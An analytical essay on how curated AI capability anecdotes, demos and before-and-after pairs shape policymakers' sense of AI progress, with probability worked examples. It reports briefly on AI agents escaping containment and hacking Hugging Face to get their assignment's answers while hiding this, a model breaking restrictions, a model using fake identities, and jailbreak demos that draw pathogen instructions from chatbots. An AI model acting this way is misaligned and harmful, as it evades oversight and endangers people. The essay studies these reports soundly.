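# Selected Examples of AI Capability and How They Shape Policymakers' View of the Pace of Progress

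## What capability anecdotes are and how they reach policymakers

People who brief politicians and officials about artificial intelligence (AI) often explain it through one thing that an AI system did, such as copying a voice or misreading an email. Many of their listeners have little other contact with the technology. They use the example to judge what AI can do, and often also how quickly it is improving, which is much harder to learn from one case.

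At one such briefing, in Sacramento in May 2025, CivAI, a nonprofit founded by two software engineers after ChatGPT came out, showed California legislative staff simulated phishing emails, fake news articles and deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings of real people). CivAI had made them with public tools and personal details available online. State Assembly member Josh Lowenthal, who had lent his likeness, told Pluribus News that the copies of his voice and image were "strikingly accurate" (*AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*). He called the presentation a wake-up call and said it showed that "regulation is falling far behind the rapid pace of AI development."

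The remark about pace goes further than the demonstration, which showed staff what some tools could do in one week of May 2025. Pluribus News describes no comparison with the tools of a year or two earlier, and without one, a cloned voice is evidence of what AI can do but very little evidence of how fast it got there. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) makes the same jump when it recalls a 2023 briefing next door to the White House. A former UN weapons inspector brought a container of test tubes to illustrate what, by his account, a chatbot had helped him plan. According to the paper, the prop showed officials "how rapidly" AI had lowered the barriers to weapons of mass destruction, but the demonstration involved only one chatbot on one date.

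### The terms

A *capability anecdote* is a single reported instance of an AI system doing or failing to do something, offered as evidence of what AI can do. Lowenthal's cloned voice is an example.

A *before-and-after pair* sets two capability anecdotes from different dates side by side to show change. Writing in a policy newsletter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, Achiam, in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, offers a very compressed pair: ten years ago AI "could neither talk nor reason", and today it does both. (Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, has written an essay of before-and-after examples.)

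In a *failure anecdote*, the system gets something wrong, usually a task that people find easy. For example, it might misreport the contents of an email chain when summarizing it.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, on which people can compare different AI models. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic with strong hacking skills, for which there is both an anecdote and a test score. The anecdote, from Anthropic's 245-page document on the model, is that Mythos broke free of restrictions and sent an unexpected email to a researcher who was eating a sandwich in a park. The British government's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos, which succeeded 73% of the time on difficult tasks that no AI could complete before 2025. People remember the anecdote, but they can compare the test score with the next model's.

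The *denominator* is the number of attempts, tasks or cases from which a reported example was chosen. If a briefer plays a recording of an AI system fooling someone on the phone, the denominator is the number of calls the system made to produce it. It matters a good deal whether the system made two calls or two hundred.

*Level* is how capable systems are at one date, and *rate* is how fast that changes. A score of 73% in April 2026 is a level; the rise from no successes before 2025 to 73% begins to show a rate. People arguing about AI often confuse the two. Another article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (April 2026) reported that most experts in academia and industry think doomsday forecasts overestimate existing technology, while AI safety groups expect the speed of development to make the public more receptive to their predictions. The experts are talking about level and the safety groups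 about rate, so in principle both could be right.

### Who shows what to whom

CivAI has also given its demonstrations outside Sacramento. By May 2025, its founders had presented to staff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a working group of lawmakers from several states, and police officials around Washington. They had also testified before a Texas House committee. They gave the tool to an Arizona official, who shared it with election officials in all 15 of the state's counties.

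In a later demonstration, which is closed to the public, an app gets older chatbots to produce what look like instructions for making dangerous pathogens. CivAI keeps it private to avoid inspiring anyone, according to States Newsroom, which also saw a demonstration of this kind. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* reported in January 2026 that CivAI had given about two dozen private showings to lawmakers' offices, congressional committees and national security officials. Co-founder Siddharth Hiregowdara told the magazine that senior staff at one congressional office were shocked. Two weeks earlier, lobbyists for a major AI company had assured them that guardrails prevented such answers.

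By Hiregowdara's account, the staff were shocked to learn that a safeguard they had heard about did not hold. This is useful to know, but it concerns what a model will refuse to do, and a model can become easier or harder to talk out of refusing without becoming any more capable.

How much ability the demonstration revealed is also disputed. TIME's reporter, who is not a biologist, could not tell whether the instructions would work. Hiregowdara said that independent biology and virology experts had found the steps "by and large correct". One of the two models TIME saw was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had run what it calls uplift trials, in which independent experts assess how far a model could help a novice, and had judged that this model fell short of its threshold for danger. Both findings could be true, since instructions can be mostly correct and still not get a beginner through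 the work. Both models belonged to an older class by late 2025, so the demonstration did not show what the newest models had added.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, held an open exhibition on 24 February 2025. It brought research groups from 14 universities to the Rayburn House Office Building, where congressional staff and Representative Bill Foster tried out tools that designed viruses, faked audio and misreported where drones were. In the group's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025), its director said he was confident that the exhibition would help motivate Congress to pass legislation.

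MIT AI Alignment, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was one of the exhibitors. Its account, *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI*, describes a system that gathers public information about a business, phones it and keeps the person who answers talking. The group planned to play visitors recordings of earlier calls to businesses that had volunteered, and to place a live call "when feasible". Recordings are practical in a noisy building, but relying on them meant that visitors mostly heard calls the exhibitors had already picked. The account does not include the total number of calls they made.

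ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants strict regulation of the most advanced AI, briefs lawmakers directly. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, its policy adviser García Martínez reports briefing more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. A little over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd and the Northern Ireland Assembly. The group has since expanded to Canada. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) counts over 200 briefings there since July 2025, reaching more than 135 federal lawmakers, or nearly a third of the two chambers.

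Governments also arrange demonstrations. Nickel (2026) reported in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* that in April 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and researchers from a government-backed centre invited House members to try AI models without their safety guardrails, and that some came out alarmed.

### Campaigners, companies and sceptics

Campaigners against AI risk have had plenty of incidents to cite in 2026. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human, and pointed to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to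 their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, lists another case, a British government report on an Anthropic model that took on several fake identities. The following day, news broke that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, describes wider efforts in both the US and the UK to ban superintelligence.

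One incident may be nearly all the evidence the sponsor of a bill like this needs if the argument is that AI agents can slip out of a test and attack a real company, since a single confirmed case proves that they can, however rare such cases are. Arguing that the danger is growing quickly also requires an earlier case for comparison, and some reason to think that people were looking equally hard on both dates.

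Some speeches include no real example of AI capability. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a debate on AI risk in the House of Lords and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare. His speech, recorded in Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), relies on a warning from the head of MI5 and on the 2023 statement by scientists and company heads about the risk of extinction. Its only vivid example of a machine resisting control comes from the film "Ex Machina".

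Companies use examples to show what their products can do. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that both companies briefed the House Homeland Security Committee in April 2026, and that Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff on what its models can do. In May the committee held a briefing on Mythos. An aide told GovExec (2026) that this was one of the first live demonstrations to Congress, though the Center for AI Policy's exhibitors may have given earlier ones. The aide also talked about American models finding and patching security flaws before adversaries could exploit them. A demonstration that alarms a committee about hacking can also advertise the model that does it.

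Sceptics also have examples, which tend to come from everyday use. In September 2026 Senator Tim Kaine told Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, that the only AI he really knew was a tool for summarising email chains, and that such tools "often get it wrong". A parliamentary staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" Both remarks are probably honest, but they describe the particular products these people had used, and an email summariser is a poor guide to what the strongest models of the same month could do. Other sceptics offer no example. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told lawmakers that he didn't think AI was "going to kill us", according to an article on Rep. Min's website.

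### Why briefers choose examples

Briefers say they use anecdotes because lawmakers have little time and know little about AI. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with it, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for simple tasks such as help with a speech. A member of the House of Commons typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none. A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and the lawmaker has to come away with something short enough to repeat to colleagues and voters. García Martínez warns that a pitch full of technical detail may persuade people in the room but then be forgotten. She often jokes that one robot doing a backflip gives people a better gut-level understanding than any polished pitch.

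The situation is similar in parts of American government. More than two dozen members of Congress and governors told Otterbein and colleagues that they had never or rarely used AI, including the chairs of the Senate's Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees. They are a small share of the 535 members and 50 governors, and others use AI every day. Representative Don Beyer went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning. But McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that even keen users in Senate offices are allowed to use only chatbots at work, not the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate about safety. To see those tools, a staff member may have to rely on whatever a visitor brings in on a laptop.

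CivAI's founders present this as a way to keep people up to date. They don't pitch particular laws, and Hiregowdara told Pluribus News that he wants policy to reflect the present state of the technology "rather than some outdated impression of it". This is a decent argument for anecdotes. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 already has an anecdote about AI failing, and a new demonstration may give them a more accurate idea of what it can do. Not every lawmaker accepts the premise. Representative Frank Pallone's office compared AI to heroin, which people don't need to try to know that it needs regulating.

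Nearly all the evidence from these channels on whether the examples influence policymakers comes from the briefers themselves. Hiregowdara is the source for the shocked congressional staff, and the Center for AI Policy assessed its own exhibition two days after holding it. Lowenthal, who praised CivAI's presentation, had taken part in it. The firmest figure is ControlAI's, that one in three of the UK lawmakers it met publicly backed its campaign statement, which acknowledges a risk of extinction from AI. García Martínez knows that politicians are polite to visitors, so she gives little weight to their compliments and looks at what they do afterwards.

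Even so, the figure doesn't measure the effect of an example on its own. The lawmakers had agreed to a meeting, and there was no comparison group. The pitch also included a list of famous signatories, opinion polls and many press cuttings, and García Martínez gives the signatories at least as much credit as any demonstration. Signing a statement about extinction also doesn't reveal how fast a lawmaker thinks AI is improving. Researchers have run controlled experiments on how politicians respond to stories and to statistics, which can better separate one influence from another.

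It is therefore unclear whether the examples that lawmakers see reflect the rate of progress that systematic tests measure, and whether seeing them changes what lawmakers expect AI to do next.

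## How one example is chosen from many attempts

A briefer who plays a recorded phone call in a congressional office has usually picked one success from many attempts. This isn't dishonest, since briefers naturally want to play a call that worked. But the selection changes what listeners can learn from the call, and simple probability shows by how much.

### One success from fifty tries

Suppose that an AI system succeeds at a task with probability p each time it tries, and that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. The system fails any one try with probability 1 − p, so it fails k tries in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

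1 − (1 − p)^k

If a calling system fools 5% of the people it phones, 50 calls give it a 92.3% chance of at least one success. Suppose that a year later a new model fools 10%. Its chance is 99.5%. A team that needs one good recording will almost certainly get it in either year, so capability has doubled and the audience hears nearly the same call. (The later team will have about five successes to choose from instead of two or three, and its best call may be a little smoother. Few listeners would guess from this that the success rate had doubled.)

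The *likelihood ratio* measures how little the audience learns. It is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If a briefer makes a single live call and it works, that result had a 10% chance with the better model and a 5% chance with the worse one, a ratio of 2 to 1. If the briefer instead picks a success from 50 calls, the chance of having at least one to show was 99.5% with the better model and 92.3% with the worse one, a ratio of about 1.08 to 1. A listener who first thought the two models equally likely should be 67% confident in the better one after the live call and 52% confident after the picked one.

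| Calls made | Chance of at least one success at 5% | Chance of at least one success at 10% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 19% | 1.95 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 65.1% | 1.62 |
| 50 | 92.3% | 99.5% | 1.08 |
| 200 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.00 |

Treating a selected output as a random one is a modest mistake, but it compounds over several examples. Suppose five briefers visit the same office, each with one success from 50 separate tries. A listener who counts each success as a random trial will double the odds five times, to 32 to 1, and be 97% confident in the better model. The correct odds are about 1.45 to 1, or 59%.

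Listeners can also misjudge the level of ability. Brundage, Little and You (2024), in *Selection Neglect and Political Beliefs*, review evidence that many people form beliefs as if what they see were representative. In their basic formula, the share of an outcome among the things people see is proportional to how common it is times how likely people are to see it when it happens. If a system succeeds 5% of the time and people are 100 times as likely to pass on a success as a failure, 84% of the results in circulation will be successes. If the true rate doubles to 10%, that share rises only to 92%. In the laboratory experiments in Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2017), some subjects corrected fully for the selection, though many ignored what they couldn't see.

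The briefer could fix much of the problem by giving the number of successes. Five successes in 50 calls favour the 10% model by about 2.8 to 1, and two favour the 5% model by about 3.4 to 1. No successes would favour the 5% model by about 15 to 1, far stronger evidence than any single recording. However, a team with no successes is unlikely to book a meeting.

### Counting the attempts on Erdős problems

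Mathematics is one of the few fields where people have tried to count AI's failed attempts. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed a huge number of problems, and a website lists hundreds that remain open. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that Neel Somani used an OpenAI model to solve one of them in January 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao called the result "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem.

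Tao also recommended a new database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven were recording failed attempts alongside successful ones. In a post that month, Tao (2026) wrote that people have little incentive to report that an AI tool made no progress, and that such reports rarely go viral. The true success rate on Erdős problems was only one or two percent, but with more than 600 problems open, that still means about six to twelve solutions, each of which can become a news story. A model with a 1% chance on each of 600 problems has a 99.8% chance of solving at least one, and a model with a 0.5% chance on each still has a 95% chance, so either would probably have led to the headline "AI solves open Erdős problem."

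The solved problems were also unusual. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* explains that AI systems working alone can attempt large numbers of problems, which suits them to the many obscure questions that often have straightforward answers. Trying every problem on the list finds the easy ones without anyone needing to know beforehand which they are. Tao therefore warned against taking the successes as a sign that the median Erdős problem was within reach.

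A success rate can mislead even when the number of attempts is reported. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes a screening of 700 problems that the Erdős database labelled open. The team counted 13 as addressed, but they had found eight of the solutions in existing literature, and only the other five seemed new. The figure of 13 out of 700 therefore combines solving problems with finding published solutions. The 700 is also doubtful as a count of open problems, because some had evidently been solved already.

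### Why the failures keep coming

The same formula works for failures if p is the chance of failing. If an office produces 500 email summaries with a tool like the one Senator Kaine complained about, and the tool is 99% reliable, the chance of at least one bad summary is 99.3%. At 99.9% reliability, the chance drops to 39%. An office that keeps using the tool at the same pace has a reasonable chance of noticing the improvement, because it may well see no new failures.

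But people tend to use a tool more as it gets better. At 5,000 uses, the 99.9% reliable tool again has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once, and the expected number of failures is still five. Someone collecting bad summaries can expect to find as many as before, even though the tool fails a tenth as often per use.

Across all users, the number of attempts is far larger. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. Failures too rare to appear in tests can therefore appear after release. A model that failed once in a million queries would produce about a thousand failures for every billion, giving a sceptic many examples to choose from. Jones and colleagues worry about rare failures because in some areas, such as instructions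 for making chemical weapons, even one could be catastrophic. Such a failure deserves attention for its own sake, but it is poor evidence that models have stopped improving.

### When the tries are not independent

All these figures assume that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. The second assumption is easy to relax. Jones and colleagues let each query have its own probability of producing the behaviour. They multiply the chances that each query does not produce it, then subtract the result from one to get the chance that at least one does.

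Dependence between tries has a larger effect. Suppose all 50 tries are on a single maths problem that a model solves either every time or never. A model that can solve 5% of such problems then has a 5% chance of at least one success, however often it tries, and a model that can solve 10% has a 10% chance. The likelihood ratio is back to 2 to 1, because every try gives the same result and the briefer has nothing to choose between. Most cases lie between this and full independence. If the tries come in batches of five that succeed or fail together, 50 tries are equivalent to ten independent ones, and the ratio is 1.62 to 1.

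If the attempts were near-copies of one another, a selected success can therefore be better evidence than the simple formula suggests. Dependence between attempts also causes reports of failures to cluster. A faulty update might spoil thousands of summaries in one morning after weeks without trouble, and a lawmaker who hears twenty complaints that day has learned about only one fault.

### Searching more subjects

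Briefers can also choose the subject. A model may be much better at some subjects than others, and people outside the company that built it find out which by trying it on their own work. Suppose its ability across subjects follows a bell curve and people announce only the best result. If they try ten subjects, the best result will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the model's mean. With 100 subjects it will be about 2.5 above, and with 1,000 about 3.2. A model that did not change over a year would therefore seem to improve as people tried it on more subjects. Sceptics who searched equally hard would find worse and worse failures.

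A popular argument about AI hype is that the results people share come from roughly the top 1% of what current systems produce, so the public, judging AI by those results, thinks it more dependable than it is. When the systems improve, their best results improve too, and the public then judges AI by those.

Selected examples do seem to make people overestimate the level of AI capability, and researchers have measured gaps between what models can do at best and what they do reliably. The argument that people also overestimate the rate of progress is less convincing. If all results improve by half a standard deviation in a year, the 99th percentile improves by the same amount, so someone who compares the best results from both years will get the rate right despite being wrong about the level each time. They will overestimate the rate if the number of attempts has grown. If people tried 100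 subjects last year and 1,000 this year, the best result will have risen by about 1.2 standard deviations, more than double the real improvement. If typical results are catching up with the best ones, comparing only the best will miss some of the progress.

Small tests make this kind of selection easier. In a simulation of scientists, policymakers and a propagandist, *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) found that real results can mislead policymakers if the propagandist shares only the favourable ones. Smaller studies give the propagandist more to choose from, because more of them give misleading results by chance. The same would happen with AI tests. If 50 groups each try ten tasks on a model that succeeds 5% of the time, about four will see it succeed on 20% or more. A single test with 500 tasks would almost never give a score that high.

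A lawmaker might even learn more from a visitor who knows less. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) shows mathematically that a listener can do better with someone who has a single anecdote than with an expert who has a vast number, if the expert's aims differ from the listener's and extreme cases are common enough. The expert will be tempted to choose an extreme case, which can be less informative even after the listener allows for the bias. A nurse who has used one AI tool on one ward has far fewer examples to choose from than a campaign group or an AI company.

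### Possible, common and becoming common

Selected examples can still be useful evidence. An example can support any of three claims: that AI can do something at all, that it commonly does it, or that it is quickly becoming common. Selection weakens the evidence for each claim to a very different degree.

As with the attack on Hugging Face, one verified case is enough to show that something is possible. If a system can't do a task, its chance of success on each attempt, p, is zero, and so is its chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, however large k is. Choosing among results can make a rare success look routine, but it can't create a success.

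It is hard to verify that a selected success shows ability, because on some tasks even a system with no ability can succeed by guessing. Random guesses on five questions with four options each will all be correct once in 1,024 attempts on average, so 1,000 attempts give a 62% chance of at least one perfect score. But guessing will not produce a proof of an open conjecture that passes a computer's step-by-step check.

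Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, recount a lecture in which Tao complained that announcements of AI results in mathematics often leave out the failures and the cost. It can also be unclear how much human experts guided the system and how much of the solution was already in the literature. If a mathematician steered the search, the result is evidence only that a mathematician and an AI system can solve the problem together. This is still worth knowing, but most audiences take the headline to mean that the system solved the problem alone.

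Showing that an ability is common requires fixing a list of tasks in advance and reporting every result. Without that, as Adamczewski and Bloom put it, announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator". For their benchmark, Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, chose 68 open Erdős problems from 652 for their interest and difficulty. Five AI models each got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, and the other four models scored zero.

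The score understates how good AI was at mathematics in September 2026. Bloom had picked the hardest and most interesting open problems he could find, which excluded any that AI had already solved. One of those was the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem that OpenAI announced in May its AI had disproved. Adamczewski and Bloom call that and two other solutions a "watershed moment". A model also got no credit for a correct argument if it failed to write it in Lean. The score shows that AI could solve problems of this difficulty for $300 each, but still rarely did.

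Even a result reported out of a total can involve some selection. Adamczewski and Bloom also describe First Proof, whose organisers gave four AI systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. This figure counts the best result from the four systems on each problem, so any one system may have done worse.

To show that an ability is *becoming* common quickly, someone has to repeat the measurement later, on the same tasks and with comparable effort. Tao's one or two per cent in January and the 3% in September can't be used to measure the rate of progress, because the January figure came from the general run of open Erdős problems, including many obscure ones, and the September figure came from 68 of the hardest left. Comparing them would wrongly suggest that AI had barely improved at Erdős problems all year. If later models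 attempt the same 68 problems on the same budget, their scores will be a much better guide.

### Why an advocate might choose an anecdote anyway

All the briefers described above chose their example after seeing how it turned out. The economists Bardhi and Bobkova (2026) find in *Anecdotes or Statistics?* that an advocate may have good reason to prefer an anecdote even without knowing how it will turn out, and even when the audience reasons perfectly.

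Their abstract for the American Economic Association's *Economic Theory* (2026) session describes what appears to be an earlier version of the model. In it, an advocate needs just enough votes to pass a policy in a referendum. The advocate commits in advance to reveal either the policy's exact average effect on all citizens or its effect on one particular citizen, and must publish the answer even if it is unfavorable. Citizens revise their expectations correctly, giving more weight to the average if they are typical of the population and to the anecdote if they resemble the person in it.

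The statistic benefits from what Bardhi and Bobkova call an *umbrella effect*, meaning that everyone responds more strongly to it, whereas good news about one person mostly influences people like that person. The anecdote benefits from a *wild-card effect*. One person's outcome varies more than an average does, so it is more likely to be unusually good, which matters because an ordinary result won't persuade a sceptical public.

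To see how strong the wild card can be, suppose that a policy's effect on one citizen averages zero, with a standard deviation of $100. The chance that one citizen gains more than $50 is about 31%. The average over 25 unrelated citizens has a standard deviation of only $20, so its chance of exceeding $50 is about 0.6%. In the model, people's outcomes are correlated, which narrows the gap between these chances. However, an average gain of $50 would persuade many more people than one citizen's gain of $50.

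The advocate does better with an anecdote when they need only narrow support, and with the statistic when they need broad agreement. In the earlier version, the best person to feature is always the median citizen. Advocates are also more likely to use an anecdote when citizens are similar, presumably because one person's story is then relevant to more of them. As the advocate adds more anecdotes, their combined effect approaches that of the statistic.

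An advocate who can choose how many people to average over does best with a *local statistic*, an average over part of the population. Bardhi and Bobkova find that this group should be somewhat larger than the smallest coalition that could pass the policy. Roughly, a national average removes too much of the unpredictability, while one person's story reaches too few of the voters the advocate needs. As the required coalition shrinks, the local statistic becomes almost an anecdote. By the same logic, someone briefing a few members from districts with large hospitals might do better with an AI tool's average result in those hospitals than with a national figure or one doctor's story.

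People who demonstrate AI usually know what the laptop will show, so their demonstrations seldom fit the assumption that the advocate commits to showing a result before knowing what it is. The live call that MIT AI Alignment hoped to place comes closer, because the exhibitors would have had to let visitors hear whatever happened. A live success can therefore justify the 2 to 1 ratio, while a recording may justify only 1.08 to 1.

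Bardhi and Bobkova's *The Power of Anecdotes* (2026) includes a related model of which anecdote to choose when the listener cares about the overall success rate. According to its supplemental appendix, a success raises the listener's estimate of that rate by the anecdote's *rarity* multiplied by its *reach*. Reach measures how closely the case is connected to other cases. Rarity is √((1 − p)/p), where p is the chance of success that the listener expected. Rarity is 1 when p is 50% and 3 when p is 10%, so with equal reach, a success on the less likely task raises the estimate three times as much.

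An advocate who has to choose a task before seeing the results risks having no success to show, because a task with a 10% chance of success fails nine times out of ten. Their best strategy is to choose the task most likely to succeed among those whose success would be persuasive enough. The most persuasive choice need not be the one that teaches the listener most, because how informative the anecdote is on average depends only on its reach. An advocate who can look at the results first avoids most of the risk. If they try ten unrelated tasks with a 10% chance each, they have a 65% chance of at least one surprising success to show, and a listener who thinks they chose that task in advance will give it the full weight of a surprise.

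## How a before-and-after pair implies a rate of progress

Two scores and their dates are enough to calculate a rate of progress, but most people who present before-and-after pairs leave the audience to guess it. The rate depends heavily on which dates and task the presenter chose.

### The doubling time between two points

Suppose that a quantity grows exponentially, meaning that it always takes the same time T to double. Over a period t it doubles t/T times, so it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the doubling time:

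doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(after/before)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.69. If last year's best model could finish tasks that take a person 10 minutes, and this year's can finish tasks that take 40, the ratio is 4. Since ln 4 is about 1.39, the doubling time is 12 × 0.69 / 1.39, or six months.

The formula can be applied to any two positive scores, but the result means little unless both scores have dates, use the same scale, and come from tests under the same conditions. Achiam's pair about talking and reasoning has dates but no scale. The formula also fails when the first score is zero, because the ratio is then infinite and the doubling time is zero however many years passed. Many striking pairs have this problem because they show AI doing something it previously couldn't do at all.

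A success rate can't double again once it passes 50%. The length of task a model can finish has no such limit, which is one reason the research group METR uses it to measure doubling times, across many models instead of two.

### Choosing where to start

Accurate before-and-after pairs from the same series can imply different rates of progress. If a score stays at 10 for twelve months and then rises to 40 in the thirteenth, a pair that spans only the last month implies a doubling every half month. A pair that spans all thirteen months implies a doubling every 6.5 months, and a pair from the first twelve months shows no growth.

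Different before-and-after pairs can suggest very different forecasts. A score that doubles every half month grows about 17 million-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 6.5 months grows less than fourfold. Briefers are also likely to choose a pair that ends just after a jump, because the jump is often why they asked for the meeting.

The longer pair doesn't always give the better forecast. If the jump came from a new training method that will keep producing gains, the thirteen-month average may underestimate future progress. Two points aren't enough to tell whether this is the case. They also aren't enough to show that progress is accelerating, because that requires comparing two rates, which takes at least three points.

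### One rate of progress, three impressions

The choice of task matters as much as the choice of dates. Suppose that a model's success rate follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that is nearly flat close to 0%, steep in the middle and nearly flat again close to 100%. The *logit* turns a success rate p into a position along that curve:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The odds of success are p / (1 − p), and the logit is their logarithm. A success rate of 50% is 0 logits, 88% is about 2 and 12% is about −2. Suppose the model's ability rises steadily by four logits in two years on every task.

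| Task | Before | After | Doubling time of the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 99.9% | 27.5 years |
| Middling | 12% | 88% | 8.3 months |
| Hard | 0.1% | 5% | 4.2 months |

AI went from usually failing the medium-difficulty task to usually succeeding at it, which looks like dramatic progress. Results on the easy task look like stagnation, and AI still fails the hard task 19 times out of 20. A campaigner could cite the medium-difficulty task and a sceptic could cite either of the others, both using accurate figures.

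The doubling times don't help much, since the shortest belongs to the task that AI still nearly always fails. Converting the success rates to odds before using the formula works better, because it gives the same rate for all three tasks. The odds of success on each rose about 55-fold, doubling every 4.2 months. Real abilities don't all improve at the same rate, however, and odds are very sensitive to small changes in the success rate near 0% and 100%. A model that answers 98 out of 100 questions correctly has odds of 49 to 1, and one more correct answer raises them to 99 to 1.

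### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers have argued for years about whether some abilities arrive all at once. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Their definition concerns size, not time, but newer models have often been larger, so a before-and-after pair may also compare two sizes. In one example from a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a model with 6 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

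*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that such jumps mostly come from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, the share of perfect answers rises from 8% to 33% to 77%. A model whose accuracy on each digit improves steadily will therefore seem to improve suddenly if only perfect answers count.

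"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used arithmetic problems to test whether apparent leaps in the ability of OpenAI's GPT-3 family came from how performance was measured. Counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers showed smooth improvement as the models grew. With more test questions, even the small models that had seemed to score zero did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

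This explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them. Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong digits is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9,724, an answer of 2,724 has only one wrong digit but is out by 7,000. They also list tasks, including one on the periodic table, where performance jumped even with partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that, even with smoother scoring, models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a threshold.

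Later experiments suggest that both sides were partly right. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting point of training. At many sizes, the models split into a group that had learned the skill and a group that had failed, often even under continuous scoring. The jump is therefore real for any one model, but the share of models that succeed rises gradually with size.

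Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found something similar during training. Their models abruptly learned skills, such as continuing a repeated sequence, at unpredictable moments, though larger models learned them earlier on average. The largest model had only 410 million parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the systems policymakers hear about.

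If chance affects which skills a training run learns, a pair of released models compares one lucky or unlucky run with another. Suppose the chance of a run learning some skill rises from 40% to 60% between two generations. That same underlying improvement has a 36% chance of looking like a breakthrough, because the old model fails and the new one succeeds. It has a 16% chance of looking like a step backward, because the new model lacks a skill the old one had, and a 48% chance of looking like no change.

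Averages over many skills can hide these steps. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of thousands of models, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends checks such as giving partial credit, separating easy questions from hard ones and varying the prompt before anyone claims that an ability appeared suddenly.

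All-or-nothing scoring is still sometimes the right choice. A payroll office can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so the share of perfect answers is a fair measure of when AI becomes useful there. But partial credit is better for predicting that date, because it can show improvement years before the office would notice any.

### Checking Karnofsky's pairs

In *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, Karnofsky (2025) collected before-and-after pairs for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank whose readers include many policymakers. Karnofsky mainly argues that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limitations. The essay is careful, with benchmark results beside its stories and several paragraphs on the flaws of benchmarks. Even so, some of its pairs look different when checked against the original sources.

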